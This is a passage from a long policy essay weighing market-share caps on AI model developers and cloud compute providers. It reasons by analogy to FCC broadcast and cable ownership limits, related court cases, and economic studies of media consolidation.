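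This limit applied only to the first 75 channels on a system, so an operator never had to reserve more than 45 for others, however many it added. An AI rule could likewise require a cloud company to reserve a fixed amount of computing power for outside developers, instead of a percentage. The company could then use every additional chip for its own models, which would preserve its reason to build more capacity. The regulator would still have to work out how much computing power outside developers need.

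### Applying the formula to developers

A developer survives if its revenue, after the cost of running its models, covers what it spends on developing them. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on models and developers keep half of their revenue after running costs. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on development then needs $20 billion in revenue, or 20 per cent of the market. Suppose also that a newcomer can win half of the customers who are not tied to a leading developer. These figures are illustrative, and the table shows how the cap changes with the cost of development.

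| Development cost per year | Share a developer needs | Open field | Cap if one leader's customers are out of reach | Cap if two leaders' customers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4% | 8% | 92% | 46% |
| $5 billion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| $10 billion | 20% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| $15 billion | 30% | 60% | 40% | 20% (too low to survive) |
| $20 billion | 40% | 80% | 20% (too low to survive) | 10% (too low to survive) |
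| $25 billion | 50% | 100% | None possible | None possible |

At $10 billion, the results match the FCC's 1999 figures. At $25 billion, a newcomer would need access to every customer in the market, so no cap could help.

The formula fails earlier than that for AI, because a cap on developers' sales would restrict the same kind of company it was meant to protect. This problem did not arise in cable, where the FCC capped operators to protect channels, which were different companies with different costs. If a developer needs 30 per cent of the market to cover its costs and the cap is 20 per cent, every developer loses money. Under the table's assumptions, a cap can work only if a developer can survive on a quarter of the market when two leaders are closed to newcomers, or on a third when one is.

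### What it costs to develop a frontier model

Nobody outside the companies knows which row of the table is most accurate. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If an H100 chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second and rented for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to run that many operations in about two and a half days.

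At that price there would be room for dozens of developers, but the final training run is a small part of the cost. Developers also pay for staff, data and earlier experiments. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon alone averages $11 billion a year, although much of that will pay for running Claude for customers rather than developing it. The fixed cost could therefore fall almost anywhere in the table.

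The size of the market is also uncertain. Menlo estimates companies' total AI spending worldwide at $176.8 billion, as 岳 reported, and models account for only part of that. If development costs stay the same, rapid market growth lowers the share a developer needs. If developers increase their spending as fast as the market grows, that share does not change.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. This helps a small company that wants to offer last year's quality, but it gives a frontier developer little time to recover its spending before others can match its model for much less. The developer then has to spend heavily again to stay ahead.

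### Applying it to computing power

The formula suits computing power better, because the companies it would cap are mostly different from those it would protect. Google's 5 million H100 equivalents are about a quarter of the world's total, so the total is roughly 20 million. A developer as large as Anthropic was at the end of 2025 needs about 6 per cent of that. If it could rent a quarter of the chips of each owner willing to deal with it, the willing owners would together need to hold about 24 per cent of the world's chips.

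If one cloud company might refuse, the cap is 76 per cent, far above anyone's holdings. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon all refused, the cap would be about 25 per cent each, roughly Google's current share. The three together held about 54 per cent at the end of 2025, leaving 46 per cent with other owners, so on these assumptions even a joint refusal would not have kept the developer out.

The cap would have to be lower if fewer chips were available to rent. Meta keeps its chips for itself, and many others are committed under long contracts. If a newcomer could rent only a tenth of the chips held by willing owners, those owners would need to hold 60 per cent of all chips. The cap for three refusing companies would then be about 13 per cent each, which Google and Microsoft would both exceed. A regulator would need to know how much capacity is available to rent, and there are no public figures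 on this.

It would also have to justify assuming that all three cloud companies would refuse to supply a rival, and the FCC failed on a similar point in 2001. The three companies do have their own models to favour, and one has already given a partner priority for chips. But all three supply Anthropic, which competes with Google's and Amazon's models. The evidence so far suggests that cloud companies are more likely to invest in a rival than to refuse to supply it.

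### Why television could afford a cap

A television station group needs a transmitter and sales staff in every city where it owns a station, and usually a newsroom. Buying a station in another city may save some money on management and equipment, but it also adds another set of these local costs. Limiting a group to 39 per cent of households therefore did not make television much more expensive to provide.

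A network is more like an AI developer, because it pays for a drama once and shows it everywhere. But the television cap limited only the stations a network owned. Affiliates carried its programmes to the rest of the country, so the network could still spread the cost of the drama over a national audience. A cap on a developer's share of model sales would limit the sales over which it could spread its costs. If five developers each spent $10 billion a year on similar models, they would together spend $50 billion on work that one of them might do for $10 billion. In return, customers would get competition and five different attempts at the work.

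Developers also sell worldwide, which would weaken the effect of a national cap. Suppose that half of the $100 billion market is in the United States and that American law limits each developer to 30 per cent of sales there. A developer at the limit would have $15 billion in sales at home and would need another $5 billion from abroad to reach the $20 billion in the earlier example. If many countries adopted a cap, developers would have less room to make up the difference abroad.

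### Is the frontier a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, because a model costs a great deal to train and very little to run for one more user. They also cite scarce talent, data and computing power, and the advantage of being first. They expect strong competition among less capable models. Narechania, who wrote the antimonopoly article with Sitaraman, had earlier described natural monopoly features in machine learning generally.

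The market has become concentrated, as Vipra and Korinek expected, but no single company controls it. In Menlo's 2026 figures, three developers received 95 per cent of companies' API spending. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear leader in mid-2023, and Anthropic has since overtaken it on Menlo's measure. In theory, a better rival could replace a natural monopolist and take over the whole market, but Anthropic has not done so, since OpenAI still has 31 per cent.

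One reason may be that running a model costs more than the theory assumes. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* cites a figure of $25 million for the chips Meta used to train an early Llama model. It also cites an estimate that Microsoft might need more than 20,000 servers, with eight chips each, to offer ChatGPT to all Bing users. At the article's price of $200,000 a server, they would cost over $4 billion. Chips and models have become much more efficient since these figures were published. But if most of a developer's costs rise with use, a large developer has less of an advantage over a small one.

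Customers' experience with a leader's model could still protect the leader. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which a company builds an application on one developer's model and gradually learns how to get the best from it. Switching wastes some of that knowledge, so the company may stay even when a rival's model would otherwise be cheaper to adapt. In the cap formula, this lowers *p*, the proportion of open customers that a newcomer can win. If the knowledge carries over to other models, the leader finds it harder to keep its customers.

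The study is theoretical and does not measure how strong the effect is. It seems fairly weak in coding, since Cursor and Windsurf could both turn to another developer's models. A bank that has spent a year testing one model for a sensitive task may be much slower to switch.

Downloadable models, many of them Chinese, also make it cheaper to enter the market, because a company can adapt one without paying to train a model from scratch. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, of more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. That is weak evidence of how many people use the variants, but it shows how cheap adaptation has become. Downloadable models received only 4 per cent of American companies' model spending in Menlo's figures, however, so their developers may find it hard to pay for frontier research from sales.

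Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that downloadable models are enough to keep the market competitive, partly because some come with restrictions and partly because dominant technology companies have used free software to strengthen their position before. Developers can also stop releasing their models. Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025, but Xu and colleagues note that it did not make Muse Spark, introduced in April 2026, available for download.

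A cap is a poor remedy for a natural monopoly, because it forces several companies to do what one could do more cheaply. Regulators have usually let one company serve the market and controlled its prices and terms instead. Vipra and Korinek similarly suggest that the leading developers may need rules like those for public utilities, covering prices, quality and equal access, while antitrust authorities keep the market open to newcomers. A cap makes more sense if the market can support several developers but a leader can keep them out. The evidence from 2026 fits a market for several developers fairly well, but it offers less support for the idea that a leader is keeping others out, since the lead has passed from one developer to another without a cap.

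### Whether more developers would be safer

Some people who worry about dangerous AI would accept a concentrated market. Vipra and Korinek explain that competitive pressure may lead developers to release models sooner and spend less on safety research. A company with few rivals bears more of the consequences of an accident and can more easily delay a release. But they also warn that a single flaw in a model used throughout the economy could cause failures everywhere at once, and that a dominant developer may gain too much influence over its regulators. Davidson and colleagues add that a few people with exclusive access to powerful systems could seize power.

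A cap might not change the number of frontier developers, although both sides of the dispute assume it would. Under a 30 per cent cap, it would take at least four suppliers to serve the whole market. On Menlo's API figures for 2026, Anthropic would have to give up 25 percentage points of market share and OpenAI one. Google could take up to 21 of these, and Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers could take the rest. Shares would then be more even, but the number of developers would be the same.

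Evenly matched developers might race harder, because none would have a large enough lead to slow down safely. But the cap would also reduce the reward for winning, since no developer could take more than 30 per cent of the market. That would calm a race for sales much more than a race for military or political power, or one driven by fear of what a rival might build.

A cap on sales also doesn't limit what a developer can build. A company with a tenth of the market could have the most dangerous model and keep it for its own use, which is what Davidson and colleagues fear. A cap on computing power would come closer to addressing that concern, but it would have to cover companies such as Meta that use their own chips and sell little computing to others.

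The number of developers also affects how easily they can coordinate. In 1999 the FCC wanted at least four large buyers of programmes, partly because a smaller group could collude more easily. For AI safety, however, some cooperation would be welcome. Three developers could agree to postpone a risky training run more easily than eight could, and a government could inspect them more easily, but eight would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

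Neither side has much direct evidence, so safety is a weak reason for preferring one number over another. A safety rule that applied to every frontier developer would be useful whether there were three companies or eight. Still, the cap could affect how well companies follow such a rule. A developer capped just above its break-even share would have little money for research that brings in no sales, so a regulator that wanted careful developers would have to set the cap well above that share.

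## What gives a government the power to impose a cap

The FCC was able to cap television ownership in 1941 without any statute on ownership because every broadcaster needed a licence from the agency. In the United States nobody needs a licence to train a model, rent out chips or launch a chatbot, so a cap on AI companies would need a different legal basis.

### The airwaves and the licence

In 1926, court rulings left the Secretary of Commerce without the power to stop radio stations from using one another's frequencies. Almost 200 new stations went on the air before Congress acted in February 1927, and the interference was so bad that listeners could hardly hear any station, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Since then, every station has needed a licence, which lets the holder use a channel for a limited time without owning it. The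 FCC may grant or renew a licence only if doing so serves the public interest, and the holder cannot transfer it without the agency's written consent.

The ownership caps were rules for how the FCC would apply this public-interest test. The Justice Department has told a court that the agency adopted them to treat broadcasters evenly and let them know what to expect. The FCC could refuse an applicant over the limit without a hearing, unless the applicant gave good reasons for an exception. In 1956, the Supreme Court upheld the national limits on how many stations one owner could have.

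### Free speech and scarcity

In the 1943 case, the FCC had barred a network from owning two stations that covered the same area, or any station in a place with so few good ones that competition would suffer. NBC owned ten stations and CBS eight, including some of the most powerful in the country. The networks argued that the FCC's rules violated their First Amendment right to free speech. The Court upheld the rules, reasoning that radio has no room for everyone who wants to use it, so the government has to choose, and refusing a licence in the public interest does not deny anyone free speech. It added that the case would be "wholly different" if the FCC had chosen applicants by their political views.

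This reasoning would support ownership limits on scarce things that a government hands out, such as federal land for data centres or time on public supercomputers. It gives little support to a general cap on chips or models. Chips are scarce, but factories can make more of them, and one company's chips do not interfere with another's.

The case also offers some support for acting early. The FCC had said that it might well have barred networks from owning any stations if the question had been new. But it had tolerated the practice for years and companies had built businesses on that basis, so it thought a forced separation too drastic. Cloud companies that have invested billions in AI developers could argue against forced separation on the same grounds.

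In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a duty on stations to give free airtime to people they had attacked on air. It held that nobody has a right to broadcast comparable to the right to speak, write or publish. If courts extended the ruling to AI, a government could dictate some of what a chatbot tells its users, which is far more power than an ownership cap requires.

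In *Federal Communications Commission v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban on buying a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. Although the evidence that separate owners would offer more varied views was inconclusive, the Court let the FCC rely on its own judgement because variety of viewpoint is hard to measure.

The publishers had cited a 1976 ruling that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. The Court replied that broadcasting was a special case because of the limited spectrum. An AI company could cite the same ruling, and the government would find it harder to answer. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that the owners of a few models could influence what people read and discuss, but justifying a cap on those grounds would invite this objection. Competition would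 be a safer justification, since the Court noted that antitrust law applies to newspapers and supports the values behind the First Amendment.

Cable television is a closer comparison for AI, because cable companies send programmes over their own wires. The 1992 Cable Act made most of them set aside up to a third of their channels for local commercial stations. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the lenient broadcasting standard to cable and held that market failure alone did not justify doing so. The government had to show that the harm was real and that the rule would materially reduce it without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

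The Supreme Court did accept that fair competition and a wide range of information sources were important aims. The government won in 1997 with a majority of five justices after gathering more evidence, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. In his concurrence in that ruling, *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Justice Stevens wrote that the case would have been quite different if the law had regulated the content of speech instead of the structure of the market. A cap on AI models would regulate structure, so it could probably survive a court challenge if Congress had good evidence of harm. The FCC did not have enough evidence when it defended its cable cap in 2001.

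A ban on owning two layers may be harder to defend than a cap. A 1984 law barred telephone companies from providing their own television programmes over their wires in the areas where they ran the phone service. According to an FCC notice in the Federal Register (1995), two federal appeals courts held the ban unconstitutional because it left the companies no way to choose programmes there. Both courts mentioned a milder plan the FCC had proposed in 1992. Congress repealed the ban in February 1996. Later that month, in *United States v. Chesapeake & Potomac Telephone Company of Virginia* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside one of the rulings and asked the lower court to consider whether the dispute was moot, without deciding the constitutional question.

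Ramzanali's draft law would similarly stop cloud companies from selling AI models. The companies could argue, as the telephone companies did, that a less restrictive rule, such as his own neutrality proposal, would be enough. This argument works only if a model's output counts as its developer's speech, which courts have not settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. A cap on chips or cloud capacity would avoid most of this problem, because renting out computing power is ordinary commerce.

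### Enforcing a cap through licences

The television cap, as the FCC quotes it, applied only when the agency granted or transferred a licence, so the agency could stop a deal before it closed. The cap did not apply to growth in a station's own audience.

An owner over the limit could also sell stations one at a time. Each has its own licence, transmitter and audience, so a buyer can keep it running. But the FCC was reluctant to force sales. When it banned new combinations of newspapers and stations in 1975, it ordered only 16 existing ones to break up, all in places where one company owned the only daily newspaper and either the only station or the only television station. Elsewhere, it feared that new owners would spend their revenue on interest payments instead of local programmes. Local owners held about three-quarters of the newspaper-television combinations, and the FCC expected many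 of them to swap stations with owners from out of town.

A regulator with licensing power still has to justify its rules with current evidence. In *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule against owning two of the four most popular television stations in a market. Broadcasters had shown that in more than 50 markets the top station had a larger share than the third and fourth combined, so a merger of those two might have increased competition. The FCC relied on its 2016 order and, for local news, on a report from 2003. The court held that the FCC's power to grant exceptions could not save a rule it had failed to justify. However, the court let the FCC leave out streaming services when counting competitors.

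The Eighth Circuit also stopped the FCC from closing a loophole. Owners who could not buy a second leading station had instead acquired its network affiliation and aired the programmes on a low-power station or an extra digital channel, neither of which counted towards the limit. The FCC extended the rule to cover this in 2023, but the judges held that the law requiring periodic reviews let the agency loosen its ownership rules, not tighten them. AI companies already design their investments around thresholds, so a law that capped them would need to let the regulator tighten the cap.

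### Growth without purchases

The American cap on bank deposits also applies mainly to purchases. Since 1994 a bank generally may not buy a bank in another state if the purchase would give it more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. A bank may pass that limit by attracting deposits itself, and JPMorgan Chase grew past 10 per cent. It could still buy First Republic in 2023 under an exception for failing banks.

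A similar AI cap would miss companies that grow by winning customers or building data centres. A cap on size would cover them, but American antitrust law tries not to punish success. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1945 that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". A developer that reached such a cap would have to raise its prices, turn customers away or split up. Congress could decide that spreading power among more companies justified these effects, even though some of them would harm customers.

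### What an AI company could sell

Data centres are the easiest part of an AI company to sell. A buyer gets buildings, chips and a power supply, and often customers under contract. But the seller can immediately rent the same chips back, so a sale does little to reduce its control unless the law also limits renting.

A whole cloud business can also be split off. Ramzanali notes that Amazon could sell shares in AWS, so its shareholders would exchange one asset for another instead of paying a penalty. He cites business experts who think the separate companies might be worth more, partly because some customers dislike buying cloud services from a competitor. That may be true of Amazon's shops and its cloud, but it is less convincing for cloud and AI models, which investors currently value together.

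A developer ordered to divest a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could keep a copy or use what its staff had learned to train a better model. The buyer would need chips to run the model and researchers to improve it, or the purchase would be out of date within months. But because weights are easy to copy, a regulator could create a second supplier without taking the model away from the first. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents, and a court could order a developer to license a model in the same way. However, each extra copy of a dangerous model would give thieves another place to steal it from.

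An application such as ChatGPT has a brand and users that a buyer could take over. The buyer would still need a model, probably from the seller at first. A regulator would then have to supervise the price and quality of that supply.

### Which existing laws could carry a limit

Congress can limit ownership under its power over interstate commerce, even when a business uses no scarce airwaves and needs no licence. It has used that power to bar railroads from owning competing shipping lines and to keep bank holding companies out of most other businesses. Ramzanali cites bills from 2021 and 2023 that would have barred large platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest, but neither passed.

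American merger law already contains a rough numerical threshold. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that a merger is presumed illegal if it gives one company 30 per cent of a market and makes that market much more concentrated, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. The threshold applies only to mergers and acquisitions. A company that grows by itself breaks monopoly law only if it wins or keeps its monopoly by improper means, and even then judges hesitate to break it up. In September 2025, for example, the judge who had found Google's search monopoly illegal refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

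The EU's Digital Markets Act covers the largest platforms, and its list of services includes cloud computing. If the European Commission finds a company in breach at least three times in eight years, it can order the company to sell businesses or temporarily bar it from buying others. These are penalties for repeated misconduct, so the Commission could not use them to impose a general cap. The EU's AI Act is even less suitable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. But it can use these powers only to enforce the Act's own duties, such as safety and transparency, none of which limits a company's size.

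British law gives the regulator more discretion. After investigating a market, the Competition and Markets Authority can make a company sell part of its business even if the company has broken no law. In 2009 its predecessor ordered BAA, which owned seven British airports including Heathrow, to sell three of them. A 2024 act added powers over technology companies with "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital activity. The regulator could use either set of powers to separate a cloud company from its AI business, but only after studying that company or market, and it could not set one percentage cap for all companies in advance.

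Japan's smartphone law, in full force since December 2025, regulates how Apple and Google run operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, but it sets no ownership limit. A 1977 provision of Japan's Antimonopoly Act comes much closer to a cap. The Japan Fair Trade Commission can order a sale of part of a business if one company holds more than half of a large market, or two hold more than three-quarters, and if entry is difficult and profits are excessive. It cannot do so if the sale would sharply raise the company's costs or make it hard for the company to compete internationally. An AI developer would raise both objections. The commission appears never to have used the power.

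A government can also limit how much it buys from any one developer, for example by capping each developer's share of its AI contracts at 40 per cent. This would follow Davidson and colleagues' advice to buy from several providers. It needs less new law than a general cap but does not restrict what private customers buy.

The closest equivalent to a broadcast licence in AI may be the American export licence for advanced chips. A January 2025 rule from the US Commerce Department would have let approved cloud companies ship chips abroad more freely under percentage limits. They would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The limits applied to where a company kept its chips, not to its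 share of the world's total, but they show that a government can attach a percentage limit to a permit.

A government could also gain the power to impose a cap by requiring permission to train a model. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the US government should be able to block risky training. Amodei also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Such rules would apply to companies that grow from within, which merger law misses. But the proposed test is how dangerous the training is, so Congress would have to add a separate test of ownership or size. A regulator with both powers might cite safety to delay a large developer for commercial or political reasons. China already makes developers register public chatbots with the authorities before launch,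 so it could add an ownership condition more easily.

### Companies from other countries

A television licence covers a transmitter in one country, and that country's government can restrict who holds the licence. American law limits foreign ownership of broadcasters, and Rupert Murdoch became an American citizen in 1985 while buying the stations that became the core of Fox. But an AI developer can serve a country without owning anything there. An American limit on how many chips a company may own worldwide would therefore bind Google but have little effect on Alibaba, whose share might grow as a result.

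A cap on sales within the country would be fairer because it would cover foreign and domestic sellers alike. Supporters can argue a large market gives its government leverage over companies based anywhere. The EU already applies its digital laws to American companies that serve Europeans, and the United States has made market access depend on ownership at least once. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The justices assumed it had to pass a test like the one for cable and relied on the risk that China could collect Americans' data.

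TikTok also shows how slowly such a threat can work. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and ByteDance handed control of the American business to a joint venture only in January 2026, keeping just under 20 per cent. ByteDance kept its recommendation algorithm and licensed it to the new company. If a government ordered a foreign developer to sell its model, the developer might likewise keep the model and license it.

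A government's leverage also depends on how much a company wants access to its market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. A small country would have less bargaining power than the EU, and customers there would lose a supplier if the company left. A government also could not easily enforce a sales cap against downloadable models, which stay in use after the developer leaves.

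## What happened when owners were allowed to grow or integrate

A government that can legally cap a company's size still needs evidence that caps do some good. Most of the available evidence comes from American broadcasting, where officials loosened several limits and economists compared what happened next in different places.

### Radio after 1996

When Congress loosened the television cap in 1996, it also abolished the national limit of 20 AM and 20 FM radio stations per owner. In its draft repeal order, the FCC cited radio as a case where it had reviewed deals one by one with "positive" results. But Newsmax, a conservative news company, warned that radio groups had borrowed heavily to expand after 1996 and that television groups already had large debts. The FCC dismissed this as speculation.

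*Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2001) examines what stations offered listeners in 243 local markets in 1993 and 1997. The 1996 act also raised the limits on owning several stations in one market, from three or four stations to between five and eight, depending on the market's size. Owners could therefore consolidate much more in big markets than in small ones, so comparing the two gives some idea of consolidation's effects. In the table, a format is a type of programming, such as country or classical.

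| Stations in the market | Markets | Owners, 1993 to 1997 | Stations, 1993 to 1997 | Formats, 1993 to 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 55 | 10.3 to 10.0 | 11.3 to 15.3 | 7.6 to 10.4 |
| 15 to 29 | 149 | 18.8 to 15.2 | 21.2 to 24.7 | 11.6 to 15.0 |
| 30 or more | 39 | 29.7 to 20.7 | 35.9 to 37.0 | 16.2 to 20.4 |

The biggest markets lost almost a third of their owners and gained only about one station each, but they gained more formats than the small markets did. Berry and Waldfogel estimated that each owner a market lost led to about 0.3 fewer new stations and 0.15 more formats. By that estimate, consolidation added roughly half a format to the average market, which lost 3.7 owners. That market gained 3.4 formats in all, so most of the new variety had other causes.

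The extra half a format is also uncertain. When Berry and Waldfogel allowed for pre-1993 trends, using the 158 markets with older data, the effect on the total number of formats disappeared, though the effect on new stations remained. Some of the growth also came from hybrids of two existing formats, which might not sound very different to a listener.

A company with two similar stations in a city competes with itself for listeners, so it has a reason to make them different, as in Posner's example of comedy and ballet. But it may not want them too different, because a wide gap leaves room for a newcomer. Two stations with the same owner in the same city had similar but not identical formats 28 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for stations paired at random. Trade journalists called one company's group of New York stations for female listeners the "Wall of Women". Shared expertise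 explains part of this pattern, since stations with the same owner in different cities also had similar formats more often than chance, 22 per cent of the time.

*The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (Sweeting, 2010), a later study of music radio, found that when companies bought competing stations, they made those stations' programming less alike, and the stations' combined audience grew. But the stations became more like those of other companies, so total variety did not increase. The extra listeners came from rivals with the same format.

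Having fewer new stations is not clearly a loss. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel calculated in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* that closing 50 to 60 per cent of the stations in most formats would be best for stations and advertisers combined, because so many stations duplicate one another's costs. The calculation leaves out what listeners gain from more choice.

None of this work tests the national cap by itself, because Congress removed that cap everywhere at once and left no markets under it for comparison. The results are about owning several stations in one city, which the American television cap never restricted.

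The gains in variety also carry over poorly to AI. A radio company that buys a competitor gets a second frequency, which it can fill with something different. A developer that buys a competitor can retire the acquired model and move its customers to its existing one. Berry and Waldfogel give a similar theoretical example in radio, in which a company that buys all three stations in a market closes one and no newcomer finds it worthwhile to replace it. The crowding result is more relevant, because a leading developer could offer a model at every price and size, including some that earn little, to leave no gap for a newcomer.

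### Local news under new owners

The FCC's evidence on television news favours large owners. In 1984 it found that group-owned stations had bigger news staffs, aired more news and public service programmes, drew higher ratings and relied less on networks and wire services. Its 2003 review found no benefit to local news from the cap. But the groups it studied in 1984 owned at most seven television stations each.

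*Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) studies the much larger station groups that grew up in the 2010s. Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray now own about 40 per cent of the stations that produce local news. The paper uses transcripts from more than 600 stations to follow 216 purchases by the three groups. Because the purchases happened at different times, it could compare each station before and after its sale with stations that had not changed hands. It measures how local the news was by counting mentions of nearby places and local politicians.

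| New owner | Purchases | Local coverage | Advertising time during the news | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | 63 | Fell by about 10% | Rose 6.4% | No clear change |
| Nexstar | 78 | Rose by about 10% | Rose 4.3% | Rose |
| Gray | 75 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The effect on local coverage evidently depended on the buyer, and all three buyers were large, so a cap on size would have blocked Nexstar's purchases as readily as Sinclair's. A regulator judging one deal at a time could in theory tell such buyers apart, but it would have to predict how a new owner would handle the news, and the FCC would have little justification for approving owners on that basis.

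Two of the four researchers had studied Sinclair more closely in 2019. In September 2017 Sinclair bought 14 stations from a smaller group, ten of which produced news. Over the next few months, those ten stations gave about three percentage points more of their news time to national politics than they otherwise would have, an increase of about a quarter. They gave about one and a half points less to local politics, which had averaged 12.6 per cent. Measured against speeches in Congress, the stations' language also moved to the right, by about as much as a typical station differs from the average.

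Sinclair's politics only partly explain why the stations it bought shifted from local to national news. Those stations spent more time on foreign policy and on the scandals around President Trump, which a partisan owner might have preferred to avoid. They did not spend more time on crime, which needs local reporters. A national story costs the same to make whether one station shows it or a hundred do, so a large group saves money by replacing local stories with national ones.

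Viewers did little to stop it. The bought stations lost about 600 households per programme out of a typical audience of 25,000, which could be chance. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had much smaller audiences than their local competitors, so the loss may grow with time, but those stations may already have been weaker when Sinclair bought them.

The studies seem to contradict one another partly because they measure different things. The FCC counted staff and hours of news, while the later researchers looked at what the news was about. A station can broadcast more news and still tell people less about their own town. The 2001 figures measured how often a station replaced its network's programmes.

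Martin and colleagues detected no effect on what people knew about their members of Congress. They think this is because a purchase usually changed only one of about four news stations in a market. They therefore see their results as an argument for keeping competition within each market, and warn against reading them as support for leaving mergers alone. In 2025, the Eighth Circuit struck down the rule that stopped one company from owning two of a market's four leading stations.

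Like large station groups, AI developers save money by making something once and serving it to many people. A change in how a model handles a political question therefore reaches all its users at about the same time, whereas Sinclair had to buy stations one by one. The protection that local competitors gave television viewers carries over less well. AI users can try another chatbot, but a handful of developers supply the whole country, and the television evidence suggests that few people switch when content changes gradually.

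### When cable companies owned sports channels

The studies of radio and news cover owners that grew within one stage of supply. The end of the syndication rules let owners integrate across stages, but economists have measured the effect of such integration on viewers more directly for regional sports channels, which show a local team's games and often belong to cable companies.

Common ownership can lower prices by removing one of two profit margins. Suppose a sports channel charges a cable company $3 a month for each subscriber. The cable company treats the $3 as a cost and adds its own margin. If it owns the channel, the $3 stays within the company, so each new subscriber is worth $3 more to it. That gives it a reason to cut its price to attract more subscribers. The danger is that it may also earn more by keeping the channel's games from satellite companies, because some of their customers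 would switch to cable to watch them.

Crawford, Lee, Whinston and Yurukoglu (2018), in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, weighed these two effects using American data from 2000 to 2010. They estimated how households chose between providers and how providers bargained over fees, then simulated what would happen if a company bought or sold a sports channel. When the program access rules worked and the channel had to deal with rival distributors, they estimated that ownership by a distributor cut cable prices by about 1 per cent, made the channel available to about 9 per cent more subscribers, and left viewers better off on average. Without the rules, some owners would have refused to sell the channel to satellite rivals. The incentive to refuse was strongest for a cable company that served most households in the channel's area, because the channel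 had few customers on rival services to lose.

This is some of the best evidence for allowing integration and regulating access, though it depends on a model of how companies would behave, and the result varied by channel. The evidence also weakens the case for a single national limit on integration, because the same kind of ownership was mostly harmless in one region and harmful in another.

AI has the same double margins, because the cloud company, the developer and the application maker each add a markup. A merger between any two of them could lower the final price. But part of the gain in cable came from wider carriage, which depended on fixed capacity. A cable system had room for a limited number of channels, while a software company can offer another model without dropping one. Refusing to supply a rival would also do less damage where a good substitute exists. Windsurf could fall back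 on Gemini, but no other channel can show the home team's games.

### Integration when a better model may come along

For AI, there is more theory than measurement. Xu and colleagues modelled a merger between a developer and a company that builds an application on its model. As in cable, the merger removes a fee. In their example, the application earns 5 per unit of use and pays half to the developer. After the merger it keeps all 5, which doubles its initial effort to adapt the model.

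A rival developer then arrives with a model that may be cheaper to adapt. An independent application company could switch to it, but the merged company is committed to its own model. Whether the merger is good overall depends on how strongly learning ties an application company to one developer's model. If the tie is strong, the company would have stayed anyway, and the merger benefits the two companies and their users. If it is weak, the merger can leave them all worse off because they miss the chance to switch.

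The loss shrinks if the merged company may use the rival's model for some of its work. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI but has not merged with it, does something somewhat similar. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), Microsoft began offering Claude in one of its Copilot products in September 2025 and extended it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint in March 2026.

This theory suggests judging a merger partly by whether the combined company remains free to use other models. Neither a share cap nor a ban on owning two layers takes this into account. A regulator would need to know how much learning carries over from one model to another, and nobody has published a good estimate. Xu and colleagues propose measuring this by having teams with different amounts of experience on one model adapt both that model and a competing one to new tasks.

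### Slowing down a competitor

Besanson models the harm that worries supporters of neutrality rules. A company sells access to its AI model and also runs an application of its own, and it decides how good a service each of its customers gets. Slower or less reliable service makes competing applications worse, and some of their users move to the company's own application. Against this, some competitors will leave and stop paying for access. The company discriminates if the profit from the extra users is larger than the revenue it loses. A simplified version of the formula for the difference in service, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

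gap = *a* × *m* × *s* × (1 − *s* + *r*) − lost access revenue

Here *a* is how much an application's quality depends on the model, *m* is the company's profit margin on its own application, *s* is that application's market share and *r* is each competitor's share. Discrimination therefore pays most for a company with a profitable application in a field where model quality matters a great deal, such as coding. It pays least for a company that earns most of its money by selling access, or whose customers can easily leave.

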